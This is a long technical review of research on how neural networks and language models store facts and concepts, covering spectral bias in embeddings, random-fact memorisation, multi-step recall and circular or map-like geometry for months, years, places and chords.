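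A model trained from small random weights learns the eigenvectors one after another. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ and starting strength s² takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) units of time to appear. With s² = 0.0001, that is 3.4 units for an eigenvalue of 3 and 9.2 for an eigenvalue of 1. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues proved this for embeddings that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For random starts, they give a derivation they believe can be made rigorous.

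In a test on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?) and the simplified model completed 65.1%. Calculating the eigenvectors of M* directly, without any training, gave 66.3%. The same calculation on the PMI table gave only 8.4%, because it is dominated by the huge negative values of word pairs that rarely appear together. The strongest pattern in the embeddings corresponded to personal names, the second to government and the third to geography, while the hundredth had no recognisable theme.

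Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, later used the formula to predict how language models arrange months and places. The formula also applies to memorised graphs. In a ring of 15 nodes, linked pairs occur 7.5 times as often as they would by chance and unlinked pairs never occur, so M* contains only two values, 1.53 and −2. The eigenvectors of M* then have the same order as those of A, except for the one that gives every node the same value, and two-dimensional embeddings would form a circle.

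With 100 dimensions and enough training, though, the embeddings would come to include all six patterns with positive eigenvalues. The circle would appear by itself only in a narrow embedding or for a limited time. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, earlier theories of spectral bias nearly all rely on some pressure of this kind, whether a bottleneck, early stopping, explicit regularisation or an objective that spans several links.

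### A network made only of embeddings

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the bias without any of these pressures. Their network, a simplified version of an older graph-embedding method called Node2Vec, had only an embedding layer and an output layer that reused the same embeddings. Its score for a pair of nodes was therefore the dot product of their embeddings. They trained it on single links with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and no regularisation, and gave it 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. Yet the trained embeddings used only two dimensions on a ring and a four-by-four grid. This skew towards the leading patterns is stronger than the skew in the eigenvalues.

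To see how this happens, let V be the matrix with one node's embedding in each row, and let P hold the probabilities that the network assigns to each node as the neighbour of each other node. The correct probabilities are D⁻¹A, which is A with each row divided by the node's number of neighbours. Gradient descent then changes V at the rate

V̇ = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. Each entry of C is the amount by which the network's probability for a pair falls short, added up over both directions. A node's embedding therefore moves towards the embeddings of nodes whose probability is too low and away from those whose probability is too high.

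The embeddings stop moving only when CV is zero. C itself can't be zero, because the correct probability of a node following itself is 0 and the softmax never gives exactly 0. The embeddings can therefore stop only when V contains only patterns that C cancels, meaning those with eigenvalue zero in C.

Suppose the embeddings start out long and nearly perpendicular. Each node then scores far higher with itself than with any other node, so P is close to the identity matrix and C is close to D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − 2I. On the ring of 15, the two patterns that make up the circle each have an eigenvalue of −0.17 in this matrix, and the strongest zigzags have −3.96. Patterns with negative eigenvalues fade. If C stayed fixed, the zigzags would lose nine tenths of their strength in the time the circle lost one tenth.

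But C changes too. As the lower patterns fade, the embeddings overlap more, each node gives less probability to itself, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The eigenvalues of the leading patterns reach zero first, so the circle stops fading while the other patterns continue to disappear. Longer training removes the lower patterns, whereas in the model of Karkada and colleagues it adds them.

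Embeddings that start small develop differently, but the leading patterns still grow relative to the rest. At the standard starting size for GPT models, all the scores are near zero, so the network gives every node almost the same probability. The circle's eigenvalue in C is then +1.83 and the strongest zigzags' is −1.96, so the circle grows from the start while the zigzags shrink.

### What is proved

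The formula for V̇ is exact, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues make clear that the rest of the account mixes informal proof and observation. Their bound on the eigenvalues of C assumes that all nodes have about the same number of neighbours, that all embeddings are equally long and that P is symmetric. They also assume that P + Pᵀ keeps the same eigenvectors as VVᵀ throughout training. They saw this in their experiments but cannot explain why the softmax, which is nonlinear, doesn't mix the eigenvectors. The symmetry of a ring makes this plausible, but an irregular graph has no such symmetry. They also do not prove that the leading eigenvalues of C reach zero before the others.

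The pattern that gives every node almost the same number is useless for telling nodes apart, but on some graphs its eigenvalue in C ends up slightly above zero. It would then slowly come to dominate the embeddings, so training might have to stop before they collapse into one another.

The cross-entropy is a convex function of the table of scores, so it has no higher local minima where training could get stuck. The tables that a network of this kind can produce, given enough dimensions, also form a convex set. If CV is zero and C has no positive eigenvalues, the network has therefore reached the lowest loss available to it. Direct calculation shows that, for the ring of 15, a circle with a radius of about 2.5 meets both conditions, so training should end there. This circle gives a probability of 0.40 to the node itself, 0.24 to each neighbour and 0.05 to each node two links away.

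So the circle is the best solution this network can reach on the ring, however many dimensions it has. This is because the network reuses its embeddings, which gives each node a high score with itself, as on the ring of six. Given that high self-score, the best the network can do is concentrate the remaining probability on nearby nodes.

The circle's loss is 1.43, while a lookup that puts half the probability on each neighbour would get close to 0.69. The arrangement with one number per link, which scores 0 for every unlinked pair, can get no lower than 2.19. The experiment removed the bottleneck, the regulariser and the multi-step objective, but it kept the shared embeddings, which also push the model towards geometry. On this graph, gradient descent was therefore not choosing between equally good solutions.

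### Zigzags and self-links

Networks with more freedom often learn a geometry that looks much less orderly. Along some directions, they put neighbours far apart and nodes two links apart close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace these zigzags to the negative eigenvalues of A. Giving a zigzag a negative weight lowers every node's score with itself and raises its scores with its neighbours, as the third number did in the ring of six. On the ring of 15, the strongest zigzag has an eigenvalue of −1.96, larger in magnitude than the circle's 1.83.

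The network made only of embeddings cannot use zigzag patterns, because a pattern multiplied by itself never produces a negative weight. A network with separate input and output embeddings can use them by storing the zigzag in one set and its negative in the other. A deeper network that reuses its embeddings can supply the minus sign in a middle layer. In both cases, neighbours may have a cosine similarity near or below zero, so a reader of a similarity plot may wrongly conclude that the embeddings contain no map of the graph.

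Adding self-links to the training data, so that each node also appears as its own neighbour, removes most of the need for zigzags because the network no longer has to suppress the self-score. On the ring of 15, the eigenvalues shift to 2.83 for the circle and −0.96 for the strongest zigzags. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added self-links to the ring and trained a network with one middle matrix, the similarities became smooth and the leading patterns dominated. They suggest that the same effect could explain a report that adding identity statements to the training data improves two-step reasoning.

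Zigzags contain information about the graph. They divide the nodes into two groups so that most links run between the groups. Nobody has yet shown whether a network can use this division when it reasons.

### From two layers to many

The two-layer analysis explains the shape of the geometry much better than it explains why geometry forms at all. With no matrix between the embeddings, the network cannot hold an ordinary lookup, with some exceptions. One is to use embeddings with one number per link. Another works for graphs whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between them, where one group has arbitrary perpendicular keys and each node in the other has the sum of its neighbours' keys. But these embeddings cannot avoid high self-scores either. The memorisation puzzle is why a network would learn a geometry when a lookup fits the data at least as well, so it does not arise in this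 network.

Separating the input and output embeddings is enough to make lookup storage possible again. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that a network with separate embeddings can store any graph as a lookup if it has at least as many dimensions as the graph has nodes.

A middle matrix also makes the analysis harder. It lets the dimensions of the embedding affect one another, so the patterns no longer grow or fade independently. Known exact solutions for deeper linear networks avoid this by assuming specially aligned starting weights. The two-layer equation therefore can't explain why small starting embeddings led to a geometry and large ones to a lookup in the three-layer network.

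Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, proved that a deep nonlinear transformer has a bias towards smooth patterns in the representations it forms while reading a prompt. They take the attention pattern as given, and their result does not cover facts stored in weights.

Deeper networks seem to learn a version of the same geometry. Transformers trained on the small graphs arranged the nodes along similar leading patterns, but less cleanly than the two-layer network did. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the spectral bias affects both kinds of network and that transformers mix some lookup storage into the geometry. If so, a change in training could make transformers' memory more geometric. The conjecture is reasonable but untested. Zigzags could also explain part of the disorder, since a transformer can express them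 and the two-layer network cannot. Training transformers on graphs with self-links would help separate the two causes.

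## Random facts stored in trainable embeddings

The memorised graphs had only one kind of link, whereas facts about a person or a country come in many kinds. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed a task with N subjects and R relations, in which each fact is a triple such as (Ada, tutor, Ben). For each relation, the answers are a random reshuffling of the same N entities, so no two subjects share an answer. Knowing Ada's tutor doesn't help predict her landlord, and barely helps predict anyone else's tutor, so the data has essentially no redundancy.

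All the relations have the same possible answers, which makes the task harder than the one Nichani and colleagues studied. Their network picked out Paris partly by raising the score of every capital. Here Ben is a possible answer to every question, so raising the score of every answer of the right kind would not rule anyone out.

When the pools are separate and each answer belongs to a single fact, the embeddings can hold nearly all the information needed to recall the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues give each subject and each relation a short code, and build each answer's embedding by joining the codes of its subject and relation. Adding the subject and relation embeddings produces the answer directly. This fails with a shared pool, because an answer such as Ben is correct for R different questions but has only one embedding.

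### A stack of answers

For the shared pool, Ravfogel and colleagues store the answers in the subject's embedding. Each of the N entities gets a random code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1, which is 72 entries when N is 4,096. A subject's embedding is a stack of R of these codes, one for each of its answers. The relation's embedding contains only the relation's number, in a coordinate of its own.

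Suppose there are two relations, tutor and landlord, and each code has four entries. Ada's tutor has the code (1, −1, −1, 1) and her landlord has (−1, −1, 1, 1). When the question is about her tutor, the network does the following.

1. Attention adds the embeddings of Ada and the relation, so one vector now contains both codes and the number 1.
2. The MLP layer subtracts from each block twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. The tutor block loses 0 and the landlord block loses 2, which turns it into (−3, −3, −1, −1).
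3. A ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with 0, erases the landlord block. It also erases the −1s in the tutor block, so the MLP does the same to a copy with the signs reversed and subtracts the result. This restores (1, −1, −1, 1).
4. The network adds up the blocks, of which only one is left, and compares the sum with the code of every entity.

With codes of 72 entries, the right answer scores 72 and no other scores more than 54. The MLP contains no information about Ada, and its width depends on N only through the length of the codes. Attention can also select the answer, either with one attention head (a separate copy of the attention mechanism) for each relation or with successive layers that each discard half of the remaining answers.

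The theorem shows that a dimension of 6R log₂ N + 1 is enough. For 16 relations and 4,096 subjects that is 1,153, which is far more than a network needs. Twelve entries of +1 or −1 are enough to give 4,096 entities different codes, and the longer codes only widen the margin between right and wrong answers. A trained network can also use values between −1 and +1, and it can store the answers as a sum of overlapping vectors, as in attribute superposition, instead of in separate coordinates.

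### Trainable against frozen embeddings

To see whether gradient descent finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise every fact, even for 16 relations. In a control, they froze the input embeddings and trained the rest of the network, including the output vectors. The network then needed 512 dimensions to memorise every fact for 16 relations. Both thresholds are approximate because they tried only six sizes. The network with trainable embeddings recalled 99% of the facts at 64 dimensions, while the one with frozen input embeddings recalled 55% at 256.

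The gap between trainable and frozen embeddings widens as the number of subjects, N, grows. The researchers fixed R at 8, varied N from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest embedding dimension that gave 95% accuracy. With trainable embeddings, this dimension grew with log N, which roughly doubles over that range. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed width of 64, and in proportion to √N when the MLP was four times as wide as the embedding.

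Both results for frozen embeddings are what we would expect if the MLP performs a lookup and its capacity is proportional to its number of weights. When the MLP's width is fixed, the number of weights is proportional to d, so d must grow in proportion to the number of facts, N. When the width grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows as d², so d only needs to grow as √N.

### Where the bits are

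Sixteen relations and 4,096 subjects make 65,536 facts. Choosing one of 4,096 answers takes 12 bits, so the facts contain about 786,000 bits. The exact figure is slightly lower because no answer occurs twice under the same relation. With 128 dimensions, the input embedding table has about 524,000 numbers, so it could hold all the facts at 1.5 bits per number. This is below the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in language models. The MLP has only about 131,000 weights, so it would have to store 6 bits in each to hold all the facts.

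The facts are therefore stored in the embeddings instead of the layers, but they are not compressed. The logarithm in the theorem is the storage needed for a single subject, and the embedding table has a row for each of the N subjects.

In the experiments, the network with trainable embeddings was smaller. It had about 1.2 million parameters at 128 dimensions, counting the MLP and both embedding tables, while the network with frozen embeddings had about 4.2 million trainable parameters at 512 dimensions. But the frozen network stored only about 0.2 bits per trainable parameter, so it was wasting space, and the comparison is weak evidence of how small a good lookup could be.

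Some recent language models use large embedding tables because fetching an embedding takes little computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a model with an additional embedding table of up to 10 million entries, or about 13 billion parameters. The model's error on new text fell steadily as the table grew, with no increase in computation.

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced one of the three matrices in a modern MLP layer with a table that has a separate vector for every token. When the text said "Country: Spain" but the researchers gave the network Germany's vectors in place of Spain's, it named Berlin as the capital instead of Madrid. They take this as evidence that the vectors contain much of the model's factual knowledge. However, the swap would have the same effect if the vectors were only keys to facts stored elsewhere, because Germany's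 key would still retrieve Germany's capital. The trained vectors also point in widely different directions, which would help them work as keys.

### New facts for an old network

Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly where their networks store the facts. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, then applied the map to other subjects. In every network with enough dimensions to memorise the facts, the map gave almost all the right answers. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance. Because the answers are random, they could not be predicted from those of other subjects, so they must be in the embeddings.

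Wide networks also stored the answers in their input embeddings when these were trainable. At 512 dimensions, a network of the same shape had memorised all 65,536 facts with those embeddings frozen, so a shortage of room in the MLP cannot fully explain the outcome, just as it could not for the small memorised graphs. The training settings may have contributed, since these runs used weight decay and a high learning rate, both of which strengthened the geometry on the ring of 15.

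An answer can be readable from a subject's vector without the network using it. To test this, the researchers used the fitted maps to calculate the smallest change to the vector that would replace the subject's answer for one relation, then applied it. They checked whether the network gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. It usually did both, although the reported scores are the best from several versions of the intervention.

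In the transfer test, the researchers froze a trained network, drew new random facts, and wrote them into the subject embeddings without any training. For each subject, they calculated the embedding from which the fitted maps would most closely recover the new answers. The network then answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts correctly, whereas accuracy should have been about 1 in 4,096 if the facts were stored in the MLP. Perfect accuracy was unlikely because an embedding of 128 numbers cannot exactly match 16 target vectors of 128 numbers each.

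The same procedure failed on networks trained with frozen embeddings. But when the researchers trained only the subject embeddings of such a network on the new facts, it sometimes reached high accuracy. So even an MLP that learned to work as a lookup can output facts stored in the embeddings, if training adapts the embeddings to it. The networks with trainable embeddings differed in needing only a simple linear code, with no further training.

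Garcia and colleagues in effect ran the reverse experiment. They stored facts about books and their authors in the MLP of a one-layer transformer, then replaced that MLP with one that held a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the network scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines learning the new facts, keeping the unchanged ones and handling rephrased questions. This shows that a one-layer transformer can work with either arrangement, but not where training would have put the facts, since they were placed in the MLP by design.

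### Mistakes below capacity

The two forms of storage should also fail differently when a network is too small. If the stacked answers have to share dimensions, the selector will pick up a mixture of them, and the network should tend to confuse different facts about the same subject. For example, it might name Ada's landlord when asked for her tutor.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by classifying every error on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations.

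| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Share of errors that answer another question about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Trainable | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Trainable | 64 | 99% | 70% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

At 48 dimensions, the network with trainable embeddings gave 36% of its probability to the right answer and 34% to the subject's 15 other answers. A wrong answer picked at random would be one of those 15 0.37% of the time. When the network was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

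At similar accuracy, the proportion of such errors distinguishes the two kinds of network well. A single error is much weaker evidence, because the frozen networks also made such errors far more often than chance. A lookup can also produce these errors if its key combines the subject and the relation, because the keys for Ada's tutor and Ada's landlord then overlap, and one can retrieve the other's answer.

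The researchers compare these errors to hallucinations in which a language model confuses one capital city with another, but that comparison fits their data poorly. A model that names the wrong capital gives an answer that is correct for a different country. The closest equivalent in the experiment is giving the answer of a subject with a similar embedding, which accounted for only about 3% of errors. The dominant error was more like answering "the euro" when asked for the capital of France.

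### Chains of facts

Answering a question such as "Who is the landlord of Ada's tutor?" requires two facts in sequence. With R relations, there are R² such two-step questions about each subject, and Rᵏ questions with k steps. For 16 relations and three steps, that is 4,096 questions per subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a lower limit on the size of a network that answers all the k-step questions at once, without writing out any steps. The answers determine nearly all the underlying facts, so the embeddings and the other weights together must have enough bits to tell every possible set of facts apart. A second counting argument concerns subjects whose chains of facts never meet. Each of these subjects has Rᵏ end points that could be almost anything, and the layers must store whatever does not fit in that subject's embedding.

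A network can meet these limits in two ways, both of which need many parameters. It can keep the embeddings short and use an MLP with about NR hidden units as a lookup table, once for each step. Or it can store the answers to all Rᵏ questions in each subject's embedding and let each layer discard the branches that the next relation rules out. Chain of thought, in which the network writes out each step, makes both unnecessary. Once the network has written "Ben" as Ada's tutor, it can use Ben's embedding, which already stores his landlord, so each step requires only a single fact.

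| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in the MLP | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
| Every answer in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Written steps | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

(All sizes leave out constant factors.)

The experiments used one-layer transformers with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions. With trainable embeddings, networks that wrote out their steps were almost perfectly accurate, even with four steps and 16 relations. These networks had been trained on every intermediate answer. When networks did not write out their steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. With frozen embeddings, networks failed in nearly all cases, whether or not they wrote out their steps.

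The experiments fit the theory, but the proven limits don't explain the failures. The count based on separate chains gives no limit unless N is at least 2R²ᵏ, which for two steps and 16 relations is 131,072 subjects. The other count allows the facts to be stored in the embeddings, where 256 numbers per subject are more than enough for 16 answers. The failures more likely occur because a single layer needs every two-step answer to be stored in the embedding already. With 16 relations, each subject has 256 such answers of 11 bits each, or about 11 bits for every number in its embedding.

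The lower limit holds for any arrangement of the embeddings, including a global geometry. This is consistent with the transformers that found the start of a ten-node path without writing out intermediate steps, because in a path-star graph one shared direction per path was enough to find the first node. Random relations have no such regularity, so the end point of each chain has to be stored or worked out separately.

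### A table in another place

The stack of answers looks very much like a lookup table. Each subject has a row, each relation has a place in the row, and the MLP reads out the place for the queried relation. The codes for the answers are arbitrary. The interventions confirmed that changing one answer does not affect the others, whereas moving one person on the circle of six disturbed that person's other relations.

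Gradient descent can also store this table in the embeddings as directly as it stores one in a matrix. With a single relation, fixed answer vectors and the same simple loss, one step adds each answer's vector to its subject's embedding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe this construction for graphs in general and classify it as associative memory.

Ravfogel and colleagues call the same kind of storage geometric, because the embeddings contain the facts and the MLP does not. Both names are defensible. The embeddings are structured, whereas in the classic lookup they serve only as arbitrary keys. But these embeddings hold only the facts in the training data, so Ada's embedding doesn't show who her tutor's landlord is. The circle, by contrast, also showed who sits opposite whom.

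Real facts could blur this distinction, because people share attributes. Suppose that every attribute has its own perpendicular vector of length 1, and that three people have these embeddings:

- Ann = London + physicist + English
- Bob = London + physicist + French
- Carl = Rome + baker + French

Ann and Bob have a dot product of 2, and Bob and Carl have a dot product of 1, although no training example needs to mention both people in either pair. A lookup with random keys would not show this similarity. Ann and Carl are connected through Bob, but their dot product is 0, the same as for two people with no connection. In the random reshufflings, no two subjects ever have the same answer to the same question, so even the similarity between Ann and Bob could not arise. Ravfogel and colleagues expect the best embeddings for real facts to reflect such regularities instead of storing each fact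 independently, but they leave that case to future work.

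## The geometry of concepts in trained language models

Ordinary text, unlike a set of random facts, is full of regularities that a network can exploit. Words for winter sports appear near the names of winter months, and neighbouring states appear together more often than distant ones. Language models trained on such text represent the months as a circle, the years as a curve and the world's cities as a rough map. How much these well-known examples show about how models store atomic facts depends on where the geometry comes from and whether the models use it.

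### From analogies to circles

The oldest example is the word analogy. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting word2vec's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". This works if each vector is roughly a sum of attributes, with king as royal plus male and queen as royal plus female. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to large language models. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that every concept corresponds to a single direction and each internal vector is a sum of a few such directions.

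Maps and timelines seemed to fit this picture. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures. They then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and each person's year of death, from the models' internal vectors. On names that the probes had not seen, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year of death. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction captures. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.)

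A single direction cannot represent a cycle, because January and December would have to lie at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore searched for concepts that need at least two dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped the entries that point in similar directions and examined the vectors each group produced. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay around a circle in the right order, as did the days and the months in Mistral 7B.

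### Why the months form a circle

In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues trace these shapes to a simple property of text. How often two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on the gap between them in the calendar. January and February appear together about as often as July and August. So do December and January, because the calendar wraps round.

If this holds exactly, the twelve months form a circulant block in the co-occurrence matrix M*, meaning that each row of the block is the row above shifted by one place. The leading eigenvectors of M* give word embeddings their coordinates. C(g) is the entry for two months g months apart, and j numbers the months from 1 to 12.

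Take a wave that completes k cycles a year, with the value cos(30°·k·j) at month j. Multiplying it by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve values. The months g places before and g places after month j have the same weight, C(g), and their values add up neatly:

cos(30°k(j + g)) + cos(30°k(j − g)) = 2 cos(30°kg) × cos(30°kj)

The right-hand side is the wave's value at month j times a factor that doesn't depend on j. The multiplication therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector, with the eigenvalue

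λₖ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°k) + … + C(5) cos(150°k)] + C(6) cos(180°k)

The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue. The two waves for k = 1 give month j the coordinates cos(30°j) and sin(30°j), multiplied by a constant, so the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The symmetry makes the eigenvectors waves, but whether the wave with one cycle is the strongest depends on how co-occurrence falls as the gap between months grows. Suppose C(0) is 1 and the value halves with each further month.

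| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.33 |

The pattern with no cycles is the same for every month, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average over all months. The months then form a circle in the two directions along which they differ most. A third direction adds the wave with two cycles, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringles crisp.

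The seating grid for the ring of six is also circulant, which is why its leading eigenvectors formed a circle.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with word embeddings from English Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows, so a curve with one adjustable parameter was enough to predict their arrangement. The months formed the predicted circle in both sets of vectors.

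"May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. The same distortion appeared in Gemma when the prompt was just the name of a month. It faded across the layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

Years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open curve. Once the average is subtracted, the strongest pattern runs from one end of the period to the other, and the second strongest separates the middle from both ends. These patterns closely resemble the tilt and the hump on the railway line. The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with small kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily.

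The test on the 48 contiguous US states was looser. The states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers numerically calculated the eigenvectors of a matrix in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between two states' centres. They chose the matrix's two parameters by eye. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a separate text-embedding model. For Gemma, they left out the strongest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names from the rest.

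The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from vectors that lie on a curve. The probe computes a weighted sum of waves, and with enough waves and the right weights, that sum can approximate a straight line. The bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of waves for a timeline, but only to the square root of that number for a map, so halving the bound for a map takes four times as many waves.

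The theory is a good approximation, but its simplest version assumes M* has no negative eigenvalues, which is not true of real text. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually predict the relative sizes of the patterns correctly but not the absolute sizes.

### A map made mostly of countries

If word statistics produce the maps and timelines, models much simpler than Llama-2 should contain them too. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors. The paper also tested vectors that each stand for one Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have different vectors. The table compares them on the same held-out names.

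| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 locates places much more precisely, but high R² values overstate the detail of its map. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for places in its country would give an R² of 0.96. Within a country, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. When Barenholtz removed everything in the model's vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, R² fell to nearly zero, although some ordering within countries remained.

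The probes also failed on continents missing from their training data, where they did worse than guessing the average position. This limits what we can conclude from a probe, but it doesn't prove that the model has no map. If the coordinates lie along waves, as Karkada and colleagues argue, a straight-line fit to some continents need not extend correctly to another. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also found signs that text-embedding models represent longitude non-linearly.

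### Erasing the months' own statistics

The circle can appear even without its obvious cause, which is that writers mention neighbouring months together. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence matrix for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set the frequency of every pair of months to exactly what chance would give, which put a 0 in M* for each pair. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased values.

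Information about the order of the months survived in the other words that appear near them. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Two months that appear near similar words end up with similar embeddings, even if the data never show them together. In a much smaller test, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar order. The number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't help, because their use doesn't vary with the seasons.

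The researchers explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words occur. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the erased block always has 144 entries. If there are enough seasonal words, erasing the block barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

In this case, a shortage of dimensions does favour global geometry. In the idealised theory, embeddings with unlimited dimensions would reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the zeros, and the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings can capture only the strongest patterns, which the months share with all the other seasonal words.

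This geometry is compact for the same reason as the circles for addition: the data are highly redundant. Twelve months and 100 seasonal words form 6,216 pairs. If the time of year explained all their co-occurrences, one position on the circle for each word and a single curve for C would replace the whole table.

Atomic facts lack this kind of support. In the training data for the ring of six, only the links themselves show who sits next to whom. The circle of months is therefore good evidence that language models find compact geometry where text is redundant, but much weaker evidence about how they store atomic facts such as the capital of France.

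### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. If a set of transformations rearranges a family of words without changing how often any two of them co-occur, the embeddings consist of the natural waves of that symmetry. For the months, the transformations are shifts along the calendar, and the waves are sines and cosines. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence values.

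Their new example is harmony. Musicians can move a chord sequence to another key (transposition) or turn it upside down (inversion), and together these operations can change any of the 24 major and minor chords into any other. In 371 chorales by Bach, a matrix with exactly this symmetry captured 82% of the variation in how often chords appeared together. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The strongest pair of directions in the embeddings gave the circle of fifths, a traditional arrangement of keys. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but the theory guarantees most of this close fit once the symmetry holds in the data.

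They also reanalysed vectors for 188 stars and constellations from seven language models, in which earlier researchers had found a map of the night sky. Three coordinates would be enough to place the objects on a sphere. But if how often two objects co-occur depends only on the angle between them, the vectors should also contain finer waves on the sphere's surface, with the coarsest waves strongest. Storan and colleagues found the waves in this order in five of the models.

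The explanation is less secure for the stars than for the chords, because nobody measured co-occurrence in the models' training text. The researchers used the similarity of the models' own vectors instead. They also found a fainter sphere in word embeddings from four astronomy books, but they chose those four out of 24 because their statistics tracked the real angles. The theory also applies only to families of words with an approximate symmetry, which many families probably lack.

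### Ten words and a beer

A circle in a plot of word embeddings may reflect chance rather than meaning. In *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics*, Simon (2026) describes betting his former labmate Karkada that he could find ten apparently unrelated words whose embeddings formed a circle. A vocabulary of 25,000 words contains about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten, so he reasoned that some must look circular by luck.

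Simon's program started with a set of words and repeatedly replaced the worst one with the best alternative in the vocabulary. It worked best when the target was a circulant table of dot products rather than a circular plot. In an afternoon of work with a coding agent, he found ten random-looking words that formed a clear circle.

The spurious circle was weaker than the real one, because its dot products varied less than half as much as those of the months. Simon also doubts that the trick would work for 50 words, let alone for the years from 1700 to 2020.

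More importantly, he was free to choose both the words and their order, whereas the calendar fixes both for the months. Twelve items can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million orders, counting mirror images as the same, so the calendar order is very unlikely to appear by chance. Simon's result is a stronger warning about automatic searches for interesting shapes. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week by examining many groups of vectors, and seven days have only 360 possible orders. Still, they found both days and months in the right order in two different models, and luck is not a plausible explanation for that.

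### Reading a fact from a subject's vector

Months and places are broad concepts. The closest thing to geometric storage of a single fact, such as which instrument Miles Davis played, would be a vector for Miles Davis from which a simple map could compute the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for such maps, mainly in the model GPT-J.

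They took the vector s at the last token of the subject's name, partway through the network, and the final vector o from which the model predicts its answer. The many layers in between are non-linear, but the researchers tested whether one formula could replace them for all subjects of a relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

They calculated W from the model itself by averaging the rate at which o changes with s across eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant offset, and β is a number above 1 that corrects a tendency to underestimate the change. They then applied the formula to other subjects and checked whether it led to the same next word as the full model. They used only facts the model already got right.

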